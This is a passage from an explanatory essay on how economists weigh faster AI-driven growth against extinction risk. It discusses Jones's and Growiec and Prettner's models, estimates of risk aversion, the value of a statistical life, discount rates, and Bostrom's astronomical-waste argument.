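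Moving the zero point to one-fiftieth of today's average consumption would fix this for most of the world's poor. In Growiec and Prettner's calculation, the tolerated risks would then be 68%, 8.8% and 1.1% for the three values of γ. But a γ of 2 would again overstate how much Americans value their lives, because it would put a year of life at 49 years of consumption. Log utility fits both the poor and Americans better. With log utility, if the average American values a year of life at six years of consumption, utility reaches zero at consumption of about $100 a year. So either marginal utility falls more slowly than a γ of 2 implies, or γ differs between poor and rich people, which the standard function doesn't allow.

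### Pricing a large risk with data on small ones

VSL estimates are based on small risks, such as the 1-in-10,000 chance in the example. In his March 2025 paper, Jones applies the $10 million figure to a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the average American produces in a year. This calculation is valid only if avoiding a risk a hundred times as large is worth a hundred times as much.

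Multiplying the risk of death by the value of a year of life gives roughly the right answer for a 1% risk, but too low an answer for larger risks. Suppose a year of life is worth six years of consumption and γ is 2. People would accept an immediate 1% risk of death in return for a permanent 6.5% rise in consumption, close to the 6% that multiplication gives. For a 10% risk, multiplication gives 60%, but their consumption would have to triple. No increase in consumption would be enough for them to accept a risk above 14.3%. With log utility, they would accept the 10% risk if their consumption roughly doubled.

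Both functions match the same value of a statistical life (VSL). The data show only how people trade money against very small risks, and the assumed γ determines the rest of each function. Jones calculates his cutoffs from the whole utility function, which avoids the error of simple multiplication, but for a risk of 5% or 10% the cutoffs depend on a part of the function that wage data can't test.

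Wages also show only what people will accept for a risk to themselves. A roofer who takes a dangerous job expects that if he falls to his death, his children will grow up and his town will carry on. Human extinction would kill his children and everyone else in the town, so his pay doesn't measure how much more he would demand to accept a risk of it.

### One person's death and everyone's

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out when the difference should matter. In their model each person faces an annual risk of death m, and humanity faces an annual risk of extinction M. A purely selfish person gives utility t years from now a weight of

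(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t.

The two risks reduce the weight on future utility in the same way, because this person does not care whether anyone else survives. If each risk is 1% a year, utility fifty years away gets a weight of 37%, and removing either risk would raise it to 61%.

Someone who cares equally about all their descendants uses different weights. Births replace the people who die, so in a family of constant size individual deaths don't affect the weight, which is (1 − M)^t. It is 61% with a 1% extinction risk and 100% without one. Having children protects a family line against individual deaths but not against extinction. This protection is only partial for anyone who values a child's life less than their own. Growiec and Prettner illustrate this with a "selfish gene" version of the model, in which a child carries only half of each parent's genes.

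They conclude that acknowledging extinction risk reduces people's incentive to prevent it, because the risk makes people more impatient. This can be true when people compare two risks that are both above zero. Halving an annual hazard of 1% raises humanity's expected future from 100 years to 200, while halving a hazard of 2% adds only 50 years. But it can't be true of someone who used to think the risk was zero, since that person had no reason to spend anything on prevention. It also doesn't apply to a one-time risk at the arrival of AI, because people who survive the transition no longer face it.

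The VSL also leaves out people not yet born, so Jones adds them as a separate term in the March 2025 paper. His example counts one future generation as large as today's population and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The loss from extinction then triples, from 180 years of consumption per living person to 540. The VSL helps him value each of those lives, but he has to choose how many to count.

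Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Those who think the first is worse usually do so because extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 1,000 years with a constant population, and could replace the loss of a tenth of its members within fifty years. Without discounting, the expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction is 100 years of the whole population's life, compared with at most five from the certain death of a tenth.

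This is a good argument against treating the two as equal, but it doesn't lower the cutoffs in Jones's second model. That model already includes later births and counts the loss of every future year, though at a discount. The example makes the certain death of a tenth less bad than his planner assumes, but it doesn't make extinction any worse.

The cutoffs fall only if extinction destroys something beyond the wellbeing of the people who would have lived. Growiec and Prettner suggest this could be human history and heritage, but they also ask whether the past has any value apart from what it offers living people. The instinct may also have an evolutionary explanation. A gene survives if some of its carriers die, but not if all of them do, so natural selection should have made people especially averse to dangers that everyone shares. This would explain the instinct without showing that a planner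 should follow it.

If a planner counts extinction as twice as bad as the total utility it destroys, every cutoff in the second model is halved, so the 4.9% cutoff for 10% growth and a γ of 2 becomes 2.4%. If extinction is ten times as bad, the cutoff is 0.5%. We can't infer what the multiplier should be from wages or safety purchases, because nobody can buy protection for humanity as a whole the way they can buy a safer car.

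## Estimates of how fast marginal utility falls

In Jones's second model, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for 10% growth is 36% if γ is 1 but 1.9% if γ is 3. Economists can't observe marginal utility directly, so they infer γ from how people work, save and insure themselves, or from how happy people say they are. Their estimates range from well below 1 to more than 30.

### Work, happiness and taxes

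A pay rise gives people a reason to work more, because each hour buys more, and a reason to work less, because they need the extra money less. If the wage goes up by 1%, the reward for another hour also rises by 1%, but the marginal utility of spending it falls by γ%. People who live on their wages will therefore work more if γ is below 1 and less if it is above 1. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty 2006) used this reasoning to estimate γ from existing studies of working hours.

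In the simplest case, his formula divides one number by another to get γ. The first is how much people cut their earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. The second is the percentage by which they work more when their wage rises 1%, leaving aside the effect of being richer. Suppose the second number is 0.2. If people who inherit a dollar earn 20 cents less, γ is 1, and an ordinary pay rise leaves their hours unchanged. For γ to be 2, they would have to earn 40 cents less, and an ordinary 10% pay rise would make them work 2% less.

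Chetty applied the method to 33 sets of estimates and got an average γ of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. For these figures, he assumed that having a job doesn't change how much people gain from spending. If spending makes work more bearable, people might keep working after a pay rise even with a high γ. To work out how large this effect could be, Chetty used studies by John Cochrane and Jonathan Gruber, who found that consumption falls by less than 10% when people lose their jobs. The largest effect consistent with that drop raises the average γ to 0.97. A γ above 2 would require pay rises to reduce work more sharply than in any of the 33 sets of estimates.

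Layard, Mayraz and Nickell's *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2007) compared people's incomes with their answers to questions about happiness in six surveys, which covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. It adjusted for differences in age, education, work and marital status. Among values of γ from 0 to 3, 1.26 best predicted the answers overall, and the best values for individual surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. If γ is 1.26, an extra dollar does about 18 times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income.

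One objection is that a ten-point scale might compress differences among the happiest people, making happiness seem to level off with income sooner than it does. Layard and colleagues checked this with surveys that question the same people every year. Happier people's answers fluctuated less, as they would if each point near the top covered a larger difference in happiness. Correcting for this lowered the estimate only to 1.24.

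Tax schedules give another estimate, on the assumption that governments try to impose the same loss of wellbeing on every taxpayer. If someone pays an average tax rate a, and a rate m on the last dollar earned, then

γ = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a).

A flat tax, with m equal to a, gives a γ of 1. An average rate of 20% and a top rate of 30% give 1.6, and British income tax gives about 1.5. But legislators also think about work incentives and elections, and nobody can test whether they were aiming for equal sacrifice.

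### Saving and share prices

Studies of saving produce higher estimates. When interest rates rise, people can gain by spending less now and more later, but those with a high γ are reluctant to let their consumption vary. In the standard model, a real interest rate one percentage point higher raises annual consumption growth by 1/γ points, a response economists call the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.

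In *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (2015), Havranek collected 2,735 estimates of the response from 169 published studies. He found that researchers discard negative and statistically insignificant results too often, which raises the average estimate by about 0.5. In a 2013 draft, *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, he put the corrected average at 0.3 to 0.4 for people who own financial assets, which implies a γ of about 2.5 to 3.3. He also concluded that responses above 0.8 (a γ below 1.25) conflict with most of the evidence.

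Chetty's average of 0.71 to 0.97 is therefore well outside the range that Havranek considers credible, and the happiness estimate is at its edge. The disagreement matters for AI because, for 10% growth, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 17% if γ is 1.26 and 1.5% if γ is 3.3.

Estimates based on saving behavior may overstate γ. For studies based on national data, Havranek's corrected average is zero. Taken literally, this means that γ is infinite and people would not shift any consumption over time at any interest rate. More likely, many people can't borrow, have settled habits or pay no attention to interest rates. The same obstacles probably also weaken the response of asset owners, but to a lesser degree.

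American and British estimates of γ from several methods average about 1.5 or 1.6. Such averages depend on whether one averages the values of γ or the responses used to infer them. If one study finds a saving response of 1 and another finds 0.25, the implied values of γ are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. But the average response is 0.625, which implies a γ of only 1.6.

Share prices give by far the highest estimates. Shares have historically earned several percentage points a year more than safe bonds. In the standard model, this extra return compensates investors for the risk that shares will lose value when people's consumption falls. It should equal γ multiplied by the covariance between share returns and consumption growth (a measure of how much the two move together). Consumption is so steady that this covariance is tiny. If it is 0.002, an extra return of six percentage points implies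 a γ of 30, and Layard and colleagues cite research that puts γ at 30 or more. They also mention a study of insurance purchases that gives more than 10, and one of game-show contestants who hardly minded risk.

A γ of 30 is not believable as a general description of people. Someone with that γ would give up almost 8% of their consumption to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%, while someone with a γ of 2 would give up 1%.

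### Risk, inequality and time

Part of the disagreement arises because the standard model uses one parameter, γ, to measure aversion to risk, to inequality between people, and to uneven consumption over time. The next table shows what a single value of γ implies for each.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain income as good as an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 | $70,700 | $66,700 | $51,200 |
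| Amount a person on $50,000 must gain to justify taking $1 from a person on $100,000 | 50 cents | 25 cents | A billionth of a dollar |
| Real interest rate at which people with no pure time preference choose 2% consumption growth | 2% | 4% | 60% |

The same person could reasonably give answers from different columns. An investor may hate risk but care little about inequality, and someone who dislikes gambling may be happy to be poor at 25 and rich at 50. No advanced economy has had real interest rates near 60%, so if the high return on shares reflects aversion to risk, saving must reflect a different number.

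The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separated the two in 1989. In their model, γ measures only aversion to risk, and a second parameter, ψ (psi), measures willingness to shift consumption over time. People first convert an uncertain future into the certain future they would consider equally good, m, and then combine m with what they consume today, c:

m = (E[V^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

V(today) = [(1−β) × c^(1−1/ψ) + β × m^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

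V is the value of the present and future together, expressed as a level of consumption. In the first line, V means next year's value, and E is the average over possible outcomes. β is the weight on the future. If ψ equals 1/γ, the model gives the same ranking of options as the standard one. Otherwise, someone in the model can dislike risk intensely and still save at ordinary interest rates.

This could matter for AI because Jones's planner uses γ to decide both how much better a rich future would be and how much to risk for it. With log utility, the planner in his first model accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction to raise survivors' annual utility from 6 to 10. Suppose the planner still uses log utility to value growth but is also averse to gambling with total utility, and so averages the square roots of the possible outcomes. A 67% chance of 10 is then only as good as a certain 4.5,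 which is less than the 6 people already have, so this planner would not run the AI at all.

In Epstein and Zin's own formula, if death has a value of zero and γ is 1 or more, any chance of death, however small, reduces m to zero and makes the whole future worthless. Modelers can avoid this by giving death the value of some very low positive level of consumption, but their results then depend on the level they choose. They therefore can't simply use estimates of γ from share prices as the measure of risk aversion in a model of extinction.

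Estimates also depend on how large and lasting the change in income is. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* attributes this to spending that is hard to adjust, such as housing. A family that spends half its income on a mortgage has to cut everything else by 20% when its income falls by 10%. After a much larger fall, it would move to a cheaper home and spread the loss over all its spending. The paper finds that people are about ten times as averse to moderate changes in income as to large ones. AI might multiply incomes over decades, so the aversion to large changes is more relevant to forgone growth. This favors Chetty's low estimates, which come from lasting changes in wages, over estimates from insurance or unemployment.

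### Testing γ against the value of life

Jones's framework makes a prediction about the value of a statistical life (VSL) that depends on γ. The VSL is proportional to u(c)/u′(c), the utility of being alive divided by marginal utility. When consumption rises by 1%, utility rises by 1/v(c)% and marginal utility falls by γ%. The VSL should therefore rise by

γ + 1/v(c) percent.

For the average American, with a v of 6, the income elasticity of the VSL should be 1.17 if γ is 1 and 2.17 if γ is 2. Doubling consumption should multiply the VSL by 2.2 if γ is 1 and by 4.3 if γ is 2.

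Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated the income elasticity of the VSL in 2017 from studies of what workers earn for accepting dangerous jobs. They found 0.5 to 0.7 among Americans and about 1.0 across other countries. In 2004, Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated that the VSL in the United States rose by 1.5% to 1.7% for every 1% rise in national income per person between 1940 and 1980.

| Evidence | Elasticity of the VSL | VSL multiplied by, if income doubles | Implied γ if v is 6 |
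|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with different incomes | 0.5–0.7 | 1.4–1.6 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Other countries | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| United States, 1940–1980 | 1.5–1.7 | 2.8–3.2 | 1.3–1.5 |

None of these results supports a γ of 2, but the lowest one can't hold for very large gains. If the elasticity stayed at 0.6, people who became 88 times richer would value a year of life at less than one year's consumption, which makes no sense because they have to be alive to consume. Workers' choice of jobs and errors in measuring income may help explain why comparisons among Americans give such low numbers.

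The change over time matches the AI question most closely, since growth would also raise a whole society's income over decades. But it may overstate γ, because Americans lived longer in 1980 than in 1940, and having more years to lose raises the VSL even if preferences stay the same. Costa and Kahn's evidence also covers one country over four decades in which incomes rose less than threefold.

### Incomes nobody has had

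In Jones's forty-year scenario, consumption grows 55-fold. Incomes in the United States are already about 50 times those in the least developed countries, but the scenario involves an equally wide range of incomes above the American average.

The happiness surveys can't fill this gap. Layard and colleagues left out people whose incomes were in the top or bottom 5% for someone with their characteristics, because they suspected that many of these incomes were errors or temporary. They also compared people only with others in the same country and survey wave, so their estimate doesn't show whether everyone becomes happier when a whole country gets richer. If people enjoy a higher income partly because it puts them ahead of their neighbors, growth that raises everyone's income will do them less good than these comparisons suggest.

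Two planners can agree about utility at every income anyone has studied and still disagree about the value of growth from AI. Suppose both have log utility up to three times today's average consumption. Beyond that, one keeps a γ of 1, while the other's γ rises to 2. Raising consumption to 55 times today's average adds 4 units of utility for the first planner and 2 for the second. As consumption keeps growing, the first planner's gain grows without limit, but the second's never exceeds 2.1 units.

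Growiec and Prettner say that their case against accepting even small extinction risks rests on a "realistic level of risk aversion" and fails only if utility has no upper bound. Whether utility has a bound depends entirely on γ at extremely high incomes, where there is no evidence. Even a perfect measurement of the average γ of people alive today wouldn't show whether the bound exists.

γ may fall as people get richer. Havránek, Horváth and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, found that households in rich countries shift more of their consumption over time when expected returns change. Studies of rich households and asset owners also find larger responses. If these larger responses reflect preferences, the gains from growth shrink more slowly than a constant γ implies, and Jones's cutoffs are too low. But rich people also find it easier to borrow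 and invest, which would increase their response even if their γ were the same.

### Rich and poor, and whose γ to use

Jones concludes that poor people should accept more extinction risk for faster growth. This conclusion assumes that the value of a year of life, measured in years of one's own consumption, rises with income. Measured income elasticities of the VSL provide a check, because that value rises with income if the elasticity is above 1, stays the same if it equals 1, and falls if it is below 1.

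For someone who consumes half the American average, an elasticity of 1.6 makes a year of life worth 4 years of their own consumption. They would accept an annual extinction hazard of up to 2.5% for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the average American. With an elasticity of 1.0, both figures are the same as the average American's, at 6 years and 1.7%. With 0.6, a year of life is worth 7.9 years of consumption and they would accept only 1.3%. Viscusi and Masterman's results across countries therefore don't support the claim that poor people are more willing to take this risk, though few of the underlying studies come from the poorest countries.

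Poor countries could also multiply their incomes many times by adopting technology that already exists, without any risk from frontier AI. Jones's argument applies best to people who have no realistic prospect of that kind of growth, or whose incomes AI would raise by a larger percentage than everyone else's.

Nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction the way a worker can refuse a dangerous job, so some rule has to combine people's different attitudes to that risk. Suppose half the population has a γ of 1 and the other half a γ of 2, everyone consumes the same amount, and an extra dollar is worth the same to all of them today. In Jones's first model, with a 1% annual risk of extinction and 10% growth, the first group would like to run the AI for forty years and the second for four and a half. A planner who adds up everyone's utility would run it for about ten years, much closer to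 what the second group wants, because running it longer would benefit the first group less than it would harm the second.

Ten years of use carries a total extinction risk of almost 10%. The cautious half of the population then has an expected utility of almost exactly 6, about the same as if nobody had ever built the AI, so all the expected gain goes to the bold half even though everyone bears the risk.

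Giving each person a veto would protect cautious people, but in Jones's model it could also let the rich block growth that the poor want. A planner who adds up utilities gives more weight to poor people's gains, because γ then also measures how much more a dollar is worth to the poor. How much extra weight to give those gains is a moral judgement about inequality, and a planner could reasonably base it on a different number than the one that describes how people feel about risks to their own lives.

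## Discount rates

Economists who compare costs and benefits at different dates usually give later consumption less weight, and γ helps determine how much less. If consumption per person grows at rate g, the marginal utility of an extra dollar falls by γg a year. Pure time preference, ρ, reduces the dollar's weight further. Together they make up the Ramsey rule:

consumption discount rate = ρ + γg.

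The rule goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), in which the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save.

Suppose growth is 2%, γ is 2 and ρ is zero. The discount rate is then 4%, and a dollar received in fifty years is worth 13.5 cents today. By then people will be 2.7 times as rich, so the dollar will do them about a seventh as much good. But because ρ is zero, their wellbeing counts as much as ours, so a year of life or an hour of the same pain has the same weight in fifty years as it does today.

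A slowdown would reduce future people's consumption, and both parts of the rule discount that loss. Extinction would take away all their wellbeing, and only ρ discounts that loss. Jones's models measure everything in utility, which already accounts for people getting richer, so discounting utility at the 4% from this example would count future wealth twice.

The rule also explains why γ matters so much to the argument from compounding. If a slowdown leaves the economy a fixed percentage poorer, the loss in dollars grows at rate g, while the weight on each dollar falls at ρ + γg. The weight on each year's loss therefore falls at

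ρ + (γ − 1)g.

If γ is 1, the growing loss and the shrinking value of a dollar cancel out, and only pure time preference, ρ, makes later losses matter less. If γ is 2 and growth is 10%, a loss of 5% of consumption forty years from now has less than 2% of the weight of a 5% loss today, even if ρ is zero.

### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod also thought that every generation's wellbeing should count equally. Nicholas Stern took nearly the same position in his review of the economics of climate change for the British government, where he set ρ at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity dies out.

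William Nordhaus, another climate economist, preferred to start from the choices people actually make and the returns they earn on capital. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Stern's discount rate for consumption at 1.4% and Nordhaus's at 4.5%. Preventing $1 million of damage a hundred years from now is worth spending up to $247,000 today at Stern's rate, but only $11,000 at Nordhaus's.

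The best argument for using market returns as the discount rate is that money has other uses. If ordinary investments earn 4.5%, a public project that earns 2% leaves future generations poorer than if the government had put the same money into those investments. This is a good reason to discount future goods, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to inherit the investments.

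It is also unclear which behavior should determine the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33% a year, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%. In *The Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2000) argue that a government shouldn't simply copy private impatience. In their analysis, a benevolent planner generally gives future consumption more weight than the representative person does.

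A more serious problem for zero pure time preference is how much saving it can require. Ramsey gave the example of a family that earns £500 a year and gets 3 units of utility from spending £200, when the highest attainable utility is 8 units a year. The family should save an amount that, multiplied by the marginal utility of a pound, equals the 5-unit shortfall. At that level of spending a pound is worth a sixtieth of a unit, so the family should save £300. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

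The Nobel Prize-winning economist Kenneth Arrow made this into a general objection to giving all generations equal weight. If humanity has an endless future, one generation's limited sacrifice can bring a small gain to infinitely many others. So whatever share of its income a generation invests, short of all of it, investing more would be better. Arrow accepted that generations have a duty to treat one another equally, but he didn't think they had to sacrifice themselves completely to it. He modeled saving as a game in which each generation gives itself some extra weight, and the outcome is the same as if everyone discounted the future at a constant rate.

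The strength of this objection depends on γ. In an economy where all income comes from capital with a constant return R, the Ramsey rule implies saving a share (1 − ρ/R)/γ of income. If ρ is zero, that share is a third when γ is 3 and half when γ is 2, and it approaches all of income as γ falls to 1. Steady technological progress would reduce the need to save, but Arrow's objection remains strongest against people who combine zero discounting with log utility.

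Arrow's argument also allows people to refuse extreme sacrifices without claiming that future wellbeing is worth less. But a two-year delay to AI would cost a generation much less than most of its income, and extinction would kill the people asked to wait too.

Another defense of discounting appeals to partiality. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, so perhaps a generation may put its near descendants ahead of remote ones. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship". He argues that several apparent limitations of the idea largely disappear when a decision concerns the whole global community, as a decision about extinction risk does. Even so, kinship gives people no reason to discount their own later years.

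### What the experts recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 economists and other scholars who had published on discounting in leading journals. They asked what discount rate an international organization should use for public projects with consequences more than a hundred years away, and 185 of the scholars gave figures.

| | Mean | Median | Most common answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
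| Discount rate for consumption | 2.27% | 2% | 2% | 0 to 10% |
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 1.10% | 0.5% | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| γ | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.70% | 1.6% | 2% | −2 to 5% |

The experts agreed more about the overall discount rate than about its components. Of them, 77% found a rate of 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Fewer accepted Stern's 1.4% (58%) or Nordhaus's 4.5% (31%). For pure time preference, 38% chose a value between zero and 0.1%, well short of the "broad consensus" for a rate at or near zero that the UN's climate panel had reported.

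Most of the experts didn't follow the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues applied it to each expert's own answers, the average rate was 3.48%, more than a percentage point above the average they recommended. The two rates matched for only 36 respondents. Many experts mentioned uncertainty about growth, the growing scarcity of environmental goods, or the case for using lower rates at longer horizons in their comments.

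Uncertainty about growth under AI has a large effect on the present value of future consumption. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, γ is 2 and ρ is zero. An extra dollar in forty years is then worth about 10 cents today. If growth were certain to be 6%, the average of the two, it would be worth less than one cent. Almost all the dollar's expected value comes from the case in which growth stays slow and people still need it. Most of the consumption lost to a slowdown would be lost in the fast-growth case, where people are so rich that each extra dollar adds very little to their wellbeing.

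Jones's baseline discount rate is also 2%, but the match is a coincidence, because his rate applies to wellbeing and the experts' applies to goods. With a constant population, Jones's effective rate equals ρ. The experts' median for ρ was 0.5%, a quarter of his baseline.

### When patience favors AI

Jones's second model compares adopting AI immediately with never adopting it. In this model, a lower effective discount rate r can make the planner either more or less willing to adopt AI. The cutoffs below keep his assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and they assume that AI raises growth from 2% to 10%.

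With log utility, total discounted utility per person is

6/r + g/r².

The first term is the value of staying at today's level of wellbeing forever, and the second is the value of growth. Halving r doubles the first term but quadruples the second, because a lower rate adds the most weight to distant years, when growth has raised wellbeing the most. At a rate of 4%, the total is 162.5 without AI and 212.5 with it, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 162.5/212.5, or 23.5%. At 2%, the totals are 350 and 550, and the cutoff is 36%. At 1%, they are 800 and 1,600, and the cutoff is 50%. As r approaches zero, the first term becomes negligible relative to the second, and the cutoff approaches 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

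If γ is 2, the total is

7/r − 1/(r + g).

As before, AI can only shrink the second term. At Jones's discount rate of 2%, this gave a cutoff of 4.9%. At 4%, AI adds 9.5 units and brings the total to 167.9, so the cutoff is 5.7%. At 1%, it adds 24.2 units and brings the total to 690.9, so the cutoff is 3.5%. Even with no discounting, the gain from AI could never exceed 40 units, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same maximum. As the discount rate approaches zero, the value of the future that extinction would destroy grows without limit, so the cutoff falls towards zero.

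Both results are cases of one formula, in which g₀ is growth without AI, g₁ is growth with it, and v is the value of a year of life today:

cutoff = r(g₁ − g₀) / {[r + (γ − 1)g₀] × [vr + (1 + (γ − 1)v)g₁]}.

| Effective discount rate | γ = 1 | γ = 1.26 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23.5% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 36% | 16.9% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
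| 0.1% | 75% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

Only the 4.9% and 1.9% in the 2% row are Jones's published results. The table's other figures are new calculations with his model. Jones also calculated cutoffs at a rate of 0.55% for a singularity that brings infinite consumption immediately. They fall from 7.1% in his baseline to 3.1% if γ is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% if γ is 3.

In the column for 1.26, the estimate from happiness surveys, the cutoff rises as the discount rate falls to about 1.5%, then declines as the rate falls further. The turning point is 4.8% if γ is 2 and 9.3% if γ is 3. For any γ above 1, a sufficiently patient planner would reject almost any risk. Cowen's preference for a rate at or near zero therefore supports gambling on AI only if γ is 1 or less.

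The experts' answers also leave the cutoff uncertain. Their median values, a ρ of 0.5% and a γ of 1, give a cutoff of 62%, while their mean values, a ρ of 1.1% and a γ of 1.35, give 13%. Drupp and colleagues asked about ordinary public projects, for which the difference between a γ of 1 and 1.35 matters much less.

The cutoff's fall to zero also depends on the assumptions that AI doesn't lengthen lives and that growth continues without AI. If consumption would stay at today's level forever without AI and γ is 2, the cutoff rises from 10.6% at a discount rate of 4% towards 14.3% as the rate approaches zero. Someone who expects human researchers to run out of ideas therefore has a reason to accept more risk as they become more patient.

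Growiec and Prettner write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a more patient population would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their figures show this for log utility. With 30% growth, the tolerated risk rises from 34% at a discount rate of 5% to 88% at 0.2%. But if γ is 2, it falls from 0.0013% to 0.0002%, a reversal they overlook in the text.

If extinction is certain but comes later, the benefits of AI arrive first, so a lower discount rate weakens the case for AI even with log utility. For 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept extinction after 30 years at a discount rate of 5%, but would require at least 85 years at 1% and 267 years at 0.2%.

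### Expected extinction as a discount rate

The weights that Growiec and Prettner derive in *The Paradox of Doom* amount to a discount rate. With a constant population and no other reason to discount, a planner's discount rate equals the annual risk of extinction. If the planner adds up everyone's wellbeing and the population is growing, the discount rate is lower by roughly the population growth rate.

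This model depends on how much risk people believe there is, whether or not they are right. Growiec and Prettner fear a vicious circle, because impatient people invest less in prevention and so make extinction more likely. They allow one exception, which is that people who believe a particular measure will work can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

That exception is broad, because anyone who proposes pausing AI development as a safety measure expects the pause to reduce the risk. The effect on discounting is also small unless the risk is very high. A 10% chance of extinction over a century adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the annual discount rate and reduces the weight of a benefit fifty years away by 5%. A 50% chance adds 0.7 points and reduces the weight by 29%. A delay that makes AI safer within two years would lose almost none of its value to this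 discounting. The paradox is more of a problem for safety research that might take decades to produce benefits.

Extinction risks from sources other than AI, such as nuclear war, also raise the effective discount rate in Jones's model. An extra hazard of 1% a year, with or without AI, would raise the rate from 1% to 2%. With log utility, the acceptable risk from AI would then fall from 50% to 36%, because humanity would probably have less time to enjoy the growth. If γ is 2, the acceptable risk would rise from 3.5% to 4.9%, because humanity would have less of a future to lose.

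Growiec and Prettner suggest addressing the paradox by building farsightedness into institutions, through international coordination on AI safety, binding carbon prices, and enforced treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their model doesn't include governments, so it can't show whether impatient voters would support such agreements. A treaty already in force could still help by making it harder for a government to abandon prevention when its citizens lose hope in the future.

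## Astronomical waste and the case for accepting long delays

Someone who gives wellbeing the same weight whenever it occurs has to ask how long the future will last and how good it could become. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a future in which people settle other star systems. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year before settlement wastes energy that could have supported people.

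The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10^23 people could be alive at once. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. The figure is higher if minds can be simulated. Bostrom assumes that a computer built around a star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17, so the supercluster could simulate 10^38 people at once. He estimates the loss at about 10^29 lives per second, though dividing 10^38 by the three billion seconds in a century gives 3 × 10^28.

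Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. Bringing settlement forward by one second would apparently do more good than almost any charity, and he notes that faster economic growth is one way to do it. He coined the phrase "astronomical waste" to describe the value lost through delay. According to *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, many writers now use it for what extinction would destroy.

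### Ten million years for one percentage point

Delaying the settlement of space shortens the settled future, while extinction eliminates it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can cause delays of only years or decades. Bostrom therefore claims that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He defines existential risk as the chance that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

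The ratio follows from the length of the future. Suppose that a settled civilization would produce w units of wellbeing a year until a fixed date T years from now, and that the chance of extinction beforehand is p. The expected total is (1 − p) × w × T. A delay of D years shortens the settled period to T − D and changes the risk to p′. The two options are equally good when

p − p′ = (1 − p) × D / (T − D).

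If p is small and the delay D is short compared with the length of the future T, the break-even risk reduction is roughly D/T. With a T of one billion years, that is about one part in a billion for a one-year delay and two parts in a billion for a two-year delay. Reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10 million years.

The annual wellbeing w cancels out of the ratio, so the trillions of lives lost each second don't affect it. They increase the losses from delay and from extinction by the same factor.

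### What the ratio assumes

Bostrom's main argument uses total utilitarianism, on which an additional happy life makes the world better just as an equal improvement to existing lives does. He thinks other moral theories support the same conclusion if they add up value across people and don't discount it over time. He also says his conclusion holds with some discounting. That may be true of the claim that delay wastes a great deal, but even slight discounting greatly reduces how much delay a given cut in risk is worth. With pure time preference of 0.1% a year, a one-year delay loses 0.1% of the settled future's value, so cutting risk by one percentage point is worth ten years of delay instead of ten million.

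The calculation also assumes that a delay moves the path of progress to a later date without changing its shape. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, derives the loss for any such path. If v₀ is the value humanity produces per year now and v₁ is the value it would produce per year at the end, a delay of D years loses about

(v₁ − v₀) × D.

The delay replaces some years at the final level with the same number at today's level. A longer future doesn't increase this loss unless it also lets humanity reach a higher level.

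Even this loss depends on a fixed end date, such as the death of the last stars. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considers a technology that leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it. Delaying all progress by a year would also delay extinction by a year. People would get the same future plus one more year at today's level, which is a small gain. He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, but he points out that historical evidence of the benefits of progress can't settle the matter.

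A permanent slowdown can lose far more value than a one-year delay. Suppose every century's worth of progress takes 101 years from now on. If value would otherwise rise in a straight line from almost nothing until the end, humanity loses about 1% of the whole future. The break-even risk reduction is then about one percentage point, ten million times as much as for a one-year delay. If value instead levels off early, the loss is tiny. Bostrom's ratio therefore doesn't support a rule that slows AI forever, unless progress has a ceiling that humanity would reach anyway.

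### Cowen's horizon and the ceiling on growth

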